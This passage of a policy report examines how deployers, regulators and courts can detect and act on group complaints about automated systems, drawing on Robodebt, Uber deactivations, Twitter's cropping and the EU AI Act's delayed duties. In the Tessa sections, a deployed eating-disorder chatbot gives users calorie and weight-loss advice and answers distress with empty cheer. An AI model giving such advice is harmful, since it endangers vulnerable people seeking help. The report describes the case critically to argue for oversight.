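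The real test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. The threshold for a flag is higher when more groups are monitored, because it is more likely that one of them will have a lucky run. For 29 groups and at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising a false flag, the gambler's money has to grow 290-fold before the test flags a group. A false flag is one that is wrong about the group's share of reports. The test does not measure whether the reports describe real harm.

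### How the test performed

The researchers first applied the test to reports in an American vaccine safety database that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a Covid-19 vaccine. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from official figures. With β set to 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at particular risk.

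This suggests that pooled reports could have revealed the pattern sooner. But the researchers already knew which illness to look for, and an administrator watching hundreds of possible side effects would need more evidence before flagging one.

Their other experiment used real mortgage decisions but simulated the reports. It covered about 183,000 people who were refused a mortgage by three large American lenders in 2019, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low compared with her income. They tried three assumptions about who would report a refusal. The table shows the average number of reports before the gambling version of the test flagged its first group.

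| β | Financially healthy applicants report most | Everyone reports | Struggling applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups the test flagged first had suffered harmful refusals at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate, so it usually found a real problem. But a high threshold could make the test very slow, and a faster version was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and struggling applicants reporting most, the faster version raised a flag after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had suffered only 1.05 times the average harm. The test also tends to flag the larger of two equally harmed groups first, so small groups may have to wait longer.

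A flag should start an investigation rather than determine its outcome. The administrator should decide in advance who will investigate and by when, so that managers cannot raise the threshold after seeing an awkward result. Serious individual reports should not have to wait for the test. Tessa's advice, for example, was recognisably dangerous without a review of 403 transcripts.

### What to do when complaints arrive

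The deployer can acknowledge the complaint, say that it is checking, and give a date for its answer. It can do this without taking a position on who is right. NEDA called Maxwell a liar, which made its later correction more embarrassing and gave other users a reason to keep quiet.

The deployer should stop routine deletion of records and keep the disputed outputs, the software version, its settings and any instructions managers gave staff. It should also get the same records from its suppliers. NEDA and Cass disagreed about whether NEDA had known about the upgrade, and a dated record of who approved it would have settled the question.

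The deployer should sample decisions about people who did not complain. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, which may be reassuring about a common fault but not about a rare and dangerous one. Thompson told VentureBeat that 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 Tessa messages, or about 25, had been "off messaging". A random sample of 300 messages would miss all of them about three times in four. For a fault like this, the deployer should search every conversation for words such as "calories" and "weight loss".

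**The deployer should test the alleged cause** by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, as the Twitter users did when they swapped the politicians' ties. It can do this with thousands of cases. It should also test explanations unrelated to the software, such as a new staff target.

**The deployer should suspend the system without waiting for proof if the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse.** A 40 per cent chance of a fault is a good reason to suspend software that may be wrongly stopping people's rent money, but not software that may be cropping photographs badly. Suspending one function is often enough. For example, a benefit agency can stop a fraud model from delaying payments and still pay everyone.

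The deployer should answer publicly, stating what it tested, how many cases it used and what it still does not know. If it rejects the complaint, people can then check its reasoning for mistakes.

**The organisation should reopen past decisions.** If it corrects only the complainant's case, other people affected by the same error are left without a correction, as happened when Australia's government withdrew individual Robodebts. The deployer has the records to find these people, so it should not wait for them to apply. Some harm cannot be undone this way. Taking the Tessa chatbot offline did not help people who had already followed its advice, though a warning to earlier users might have.

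### Access for outsiders and protection for critics

Twitter's checks show why outsiders need access too. Users had complained that its image crops sometimes showed women's bodies instead of their faces. The company examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women and found that only about 3% of the crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

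Twitter also released its code, which Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran on 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events for *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. They found that 138 of the crops (41 per cent) focused on the body, often because the model had picked out a sponsor's logo behind the woman. Twitter's explanation was therefore broadly right, but its sample had missed a setting in which the problem was common.

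Few deployers can publish everything, but a benefit agency, for example, could let approved researchers study its records in a secure room, with names removed. Deployers that give outsiders access still need internal checks. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's openness but said companies also need their own teams looking for bias and harm.

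People will report problems only if they think it is safe. The deployer should forbid managers from dismissing, deactivating or publicly attacking anyone for complaining. It should also have someone the managers don't control review any penalty imposed soon after a complaint. An independent body could hold the names of people who report problems and give the deployer only the details it needs to investigate.

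Staff need this protection as well. Workers on NEDA's telephone helpline had voted to unionise before the charity announced it would close the service. Three days before Maxwell's post, they warned that replacing them with a chatbot would harm people with eating disorders, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. NEDA denied that the closure was related to the union. The dispute made it easy to dismiss the workers' warning as self-interest, although they knew better than most people what callers asked.

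### When suspension hurts other people

Tessa's original course, *Body Positive*, reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk women, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*. NEDA withdrew Tessa two days before closing a helpline that had heard from nearly 70,000 people the previous year, according to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. People looking for help would soon have neither service, though NEDA still offered a screening tool and a directory of other help.

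This was a good reason to keep the helpline open for longer, but not to leave a dangerous chatbot running. NEDA might also have asked Cass to restore the prewritten version, which would have been safer than the upgrade but not entirely safe. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites an exchange from earlier research in which a user told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

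A deployer should plan its fallback before launch, while it still has staff who can do the work. If suspension would stop an essential service and there is no fallback, the deployer may have to keep the system running and have a person check every harmful decision before it takes effect.

### When people manipulate reports

NEDA also argued that people had been trying to trick Tessa. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600 per cent and that the pattern suggested "bad actors". Some visitors were probably trying to provoke a bad answer, since the planned closure of the helpline had been in the news. But Maxwell began with an ordinary question, and Conason said her questions were typical of what her clients struggle with. Even if someone provoked a bad answer on purpose, it still matters if an unwell person might ask the same question.

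Manipulation is a bigger danger when the evidence is a count. In the example above, 67 false reports among the group's 100 would make a system that harms all groups equally look three times as harmful to that group. The administrator can reduce the risk by counting each person once, matching reports to real accounts or decisions, and checking a random sample of them. It should not discard reports merely because they arrived together or used the same wording, since union members may be using a shared template to describe genuine experiences.

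### When consultation is for show

A deployer can invite complaints and acknowledge them without changing anything, and even a public reply may not reveal whether anything changed. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly, but Dai, Raji and colleagues note that it never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

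Consultation is more useful while the design can still change. Researchers in Australia later developed a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment, with help from psychologists and people who had experienced eating disorders. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes their feedback on its tone, content and handling of risk. In the trial reported in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, the chatbot produced small to moderate improvements. The trial did not compare it with a version designed without this consultation, so it cannot show how much the consultation contributed.

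People can judge a consultation more easily if the deployer says beforehand which decisions are still open, then publishes each main request with its response and reasons. They still can't make the deployer act, whereas Hollywood writers bargained for terms on AI that their union can enforce. A deployer that wants people to trust its reporting scheme could give up some control over when to act, for example by letting an independent panel order the system's suspension when reports reach the agreed threshold.

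## What should regulators, courts and legislators do with these signals?

A deployer that will not investigate its own system usually changes the system only when a regulator, court or legislature makes the deployer do so. European law gives affected groups several ways to involve these bodies, but most do not entitle the groups to a decision by a particular date. The EU has also postponed many of the duties in its AI Act that would let people find out which systems are used to judge them.

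### Which legal routes can a group use?

Anyone in the EU can complain to a data protection authority under the GDPR. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as the LDH did for French Uber drivers. A country may also let such organisations complain without anyone's authorisation, which helps when people are afraid to give their names. The authority can then demand records that the complainants could not have obtained themselves.

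A data protection authority does not have to decide quickly. A complainant who has heard nothing for three months can go to court, but the authority can meet that deadline just by writing that its investigation continues. The Dutch authority took more than five years to decide the case on Uber's deactivations. From April 2027, a separate EU regulation will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

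Since 2020, Dutch law has also let a foundation or association claim damages for a whole group. Judges check that the organisation is representative, properly run and able to pay for the case. People living in the Netherlands belong to the group unless they opt out, so someone who never hears of the case can still benefit. People abroad normally have to opt in, which matters for a case like Worker Info Exchange's, on behalf of drivers across the EU and the UK.

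In Britain, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets consumer organisations approved by ministers make a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must publish a response with reasons within 90 days. In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that insurers, mobile phone companies and others charged loyal customers more than new ones. Many loyal customers did not know they were overpaying. The CMA responded in 82 days and put the cost at about £4 billion a year. But the deadline covers only the response, and a ban on the practice in home and motor insurance did not take effect until January 2022, more than three years after the complaint.

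| Route | Who can use it | Information it can unlock | When an answer is due | Can it halt the harm meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR complaint | Affected people, or a non-profit acting for them | Records the authority demands from the deployer | Progress or outcome within three months | Yes, if the authority orders a temporary ban |
| Dutch collective action | A foundation or association that passes the court's checks | Specific documents the court orders a party to produce | No fixed date | Yes, if the court makes an interim order |
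| UK super-complaint to the CMA | Approved consumer organisations | Whatever the CMA gathers if it investigates | 90 days | Not by itself |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Records the authority demands | No fixed date | Only if the authority uses its own powers |
| Review under the Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Written reasons for the decision | Two weeks | Not automatically |

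British regulators for finance, online safety and policing accept super-complaints too, but none of these routes covers decisions by a benefits agency.

### What does the AI Act require in December 2026?

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use for hiring and public bodies use to decide on benefits. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The reasons it gives are late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

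| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (Article 26) | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them (Article 26) | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Anyone may complain about a breach of the Act (Article 85) | Applies, but only to duties already in force |
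| People whom a high-risk system's output seriously affects may ask the deployer to explain its decision (Article 86) | Not expressly postponed, but doubtful |
| Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents (Article 73) | Not expressly postponed, but doubtful |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but did not mention Article 73, on reporting incidents, or Article 86, on the right to an explanation, so it is unclear whether those two articles apply yet. The rest of the Act began to apply in August, so a rejected job applicant could argue that she already has a right to an explanation. The employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies. The employer's argument looks stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

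Incident reports would depend on the developer even if the duty to file them already applied. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, presents the reports as a way to detect risks early. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, and the Act also counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But an affected person cannot file a report herself, and a developer cannot report a wrongly stopped benefit it has never heard about. The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in summer 2026.

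Older systems may stay exempt for longer. The high-risk duties do not apply to a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of the same model can also stay exempt, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a benefit agency could run an existing fraud model for more than three and a half years from now without meeting these duties. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

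People can already complain about practices that the Act bans, such as exploiting someone's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU's AI Office handles complaints about systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as ChatGPT, and about systems inside the largest online platforms. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complainants must identify themselves, and complaints about other systems go to national authorities. FPF found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and that three more countries' notifications were awaiting final national decisions.

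Article 85 of the *EU AI Act* requires authorities to take complaints from the public "into account" but sets no deadline for a reply. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, however, the Omnibus gives the Office four months to say whether it will act or to explain why not. If it acts, the Office can enter business premises, order a company to keep records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

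Article 110 of the EU AI Act adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of a group. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the start date for Articles 102 to 110. Group enforcement could help chatbot users, but drivers complaining about their work and parents complaining about a state allowance are not acting as consumers.

### Platform workers' rights and the missed deadline

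The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers much of what Uber drivers had tried to win in court. Platforms have to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what the main factors in those decisions are. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

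The Amsterdam judges dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic, and the directive tries to prevent such reviews by requiring reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule the software. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, but it suggests that a review after deactivation comes too late for many people who did nothing wrong.

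Representatives gain more than individual workers do. Platforms must involve them in assessing the effects of automated systems at least every two years, and consult them before making substantial changes. Representatives can also choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The expert could ask for a comparison between drivers, which can't be made from one person's records. But the rights to consultation and an expert belong to representatives of employees, so drivers whom a court considers self-employed, like those who joined Uber's side in Amsterdam, could be left without either.

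EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Simet and Bacciarelli's article, published a day before the deadline, did not yet count Lithuania. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the directive, while Cyprus and Malta already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

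People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law, so the delay means that a driver in France or the Netherlands still has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, but the process is slow. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delay in adopting whistleblower protections that were due in 2021.

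National law may not be enough either. Spain's Riders' Law of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees. The Social Europe article *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* found that workers, unions and labour inspectors all knew that one delivery company was evading it. A year after the law took effect, the authorities had not enforced any penalty against the company.

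### What Australia has changed since Robodebt

Australia's clearest reform concerns tribunal rulings. The country replaced its old tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish its significant decisions. Its president can also send a case that raises an important general issue to a special panel, whose guidance other members must take into account. A panel ruling would have made it harder for the department to justify continuing Robodebt by citing disagreement among members.

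Parliament also amended the Privacy Act in 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses to make decisions that could significantly affect people. These statements are general, so a person will not learn from them that software was used in her case. A privacy policy that mentioned tax records would not have revealed that Centrelink was averaging them.

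The Royal Commission had proposed much more. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a plain explanation of how each system works, a clear way to seek review, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit these systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and a year later it consulted the public on the framework. Neither step imposes duties on any agency, so these proposals lack the force of the tribunal and privacy reforms.

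### A duty to answer

Existing law contains some version of every measure the earlier cases support, but usually for fewer people than need it. Super-complaints show that a regulator can answer a group within 90 days, and the AI Office has four months to answer a national authority. Legislators could extend this duty to reply by a deadline to cover complaints from groups of benefit claimants, workers and job applicants.

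A deadline alone might have made things worse in the Dutch case. With 90 days to respond, the data protection authority might have published the tax office's false denial and closed the case. In Australia, the government used the Ombudsman's misinformed report to defend Robodebt. A regulator should therefore have to state which records it examined itself and which claims it took from the deployer.

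The duty should also cover groups that ministers have not approved in advance. The volunteers behind #NotMyDebt organised within months, and no approved list would have included them. A complaint could count as credible if it identifies the decision or rule at issue, includes evidence that others can check, and gives a reason to think that more people are affected, such as a rule that applies to everybody.

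Some complaints will be tactical. A taxi company might pay for a campaign against Uber, or a union might complain about software to gain an advantage in pay talks. The regulator can ask complainants who is funding them and quickly reject repeat complaints that contain nothing new. It should penalise only deliberate falsehoods, because people who cannot see inside a system will often make honest mistakes about it. Tactical complainants also gain much less from a duty to answer complaints than they would from a duty to act on them.

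### Rulings that apply to more than one person

Publishing the tribunal's rulings against Robodebt would have let lawyers use them in later cases, but someone also has to count how often an agency loses. A legislature could require an agency that repeatedly loses on the same legal ground to either appeal or change its practice.

If the limit had been ten losses, the department would have had to defend averaging in public or abandon it by the end of May 2017, about 30 months before it stopped. The old tribunal had rejected the method about 29 times by then. Ten is an arbitrary figure, and an agency that makes millions of decisions may lose ten cases through bad luck with the evidence. Counting only rulings that reject the agency's legal method would avoid most of that problem.

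This rule would have helped Dutch parents less. Their highest court sided with the tax office until 2019, so a count of its rulings would have made the all-or-nothing approach look sound. The rule might still have drawn attention to the lower courts that disagreed, including the one in Rotterdam, if the Netherlands had published more of its judgments.

### Suspending a system before the final ruling

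The Arkansas and Idaho cases support asking, at the first hearing, whether an interim order should cover everyone in the same position as the people who sued. An early court order in Arkansas covered only those who had sued, while Idaho's court protected everyone on the programme well before it ruled on the software. EU data protection authorities and Dutch courts can already order a temporary halt, but they do not have to.

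The answer depends on which mistake would be easier to undo. Suppose an agency is collecting debts that may be unlawful, and a court could stop it for a year. If the debts turn out to be valid, the delay costs the government A$100 per debt in interest and administration. If they turn out to be unlawful, collecting them in the meantime does A$1,000 worth of harm to each person. Where p is the probability that the debts are unlawful, stopping collection is the better choice if:

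p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 100

That is true whenever p is above about 9 per cent. The figures are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic, because a government can collect a valid debt later, while a family cannot always get back a home it lost. The opposite choice could be better for a system that screens people for urgent medical care.

### Who pays for a test case?

Commercial funders look for cases with a large payout, which is why one backed the Robodebt appeal. They would have had no interest in Deanna Amato's case, which depended on publicly funded lawyers. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider the role of such lawyers when it next reviewed legal aid funding, which is weaker than recommending a particular sum.

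A public fund for test cases would address the free-rider problem directly, because taxpayers would share the expense. An independent board should choose the cases, since ministers would be reluctant to pay for a challenge to their own policy. Funding would not have kept Madeleine Masterton's case going, so courts could also be allowed to continue a case when an agency gives way to one person but keeps using the same method on others. American federal courts can already rule on some disputes that have ended, if such disputes keep recurring but end too soon for a judge to decide them.

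### Protecting people who complain

Retaliation can be automatic. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it could penalize strikers even if no manager meant to. A regulator looking for retaliation therefore has to check what happens to people's scores and work after a protest, as well as what managers intended.

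The Platform Work Directive prohibits retaliation against workers who use their rights, once their countries have adopted it. Whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). They can also report anonymously to the AI Office. But these rules cover only people with a professional connection to an AI company, so a benefit claimant or chatbot user who complains gets neither protection.

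Legislators could give affected people the same protection and make the deployer justify any penalty it imposes soon after a complaint. They could also forbid ministers from releasing a complainant's personal information to answer criticism, a practice that occurred during Robodebt. None of the cases shows how many more people would come forward with these protections. The argument for them rests on the harm retaliation did to people who spoke up and on the Royal Commission's finding that it discouraged others.

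### Inspecting where nobody complains

A duty to answer complaints would favour people who already know how to complain. It could also draw staff away from inspections, because a regulator that must answer complaints within 90 days will tend to put off work that has no deadline. Politicians already tend to prefer complaint-driven oversight to routine inspections, and the duty would give them another reason to cut inspections.

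The best protection is to reserve part of the regulator's budget for inspections that are not prompted by complaints. Some of these should be random. In the invented example of Groups A and B, the harm rates were 2 and 6 per cent. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen people from each group, they would expect to find about 6 harmed people in Group A and 18 in Group B. Unlike the count of reports, these results would rank the groups correctly.

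Other inspections should go to places where a system makes many decisions but produces unusually few complaints. The New York studies of 311 calls support this, but a regulator would need its random sample to check whether the same pattern holds for benefit decisions or hiring software.

The AI Office can already investigate on its own initiative, but the AI Act does not require it to look for groups that stay silent. A national authority with a small staff may be unable to check even 600 files. It could start with one system and require the deployer to supply the files, but choose the sample itself so that the deployer cannot leave out awkward cases.
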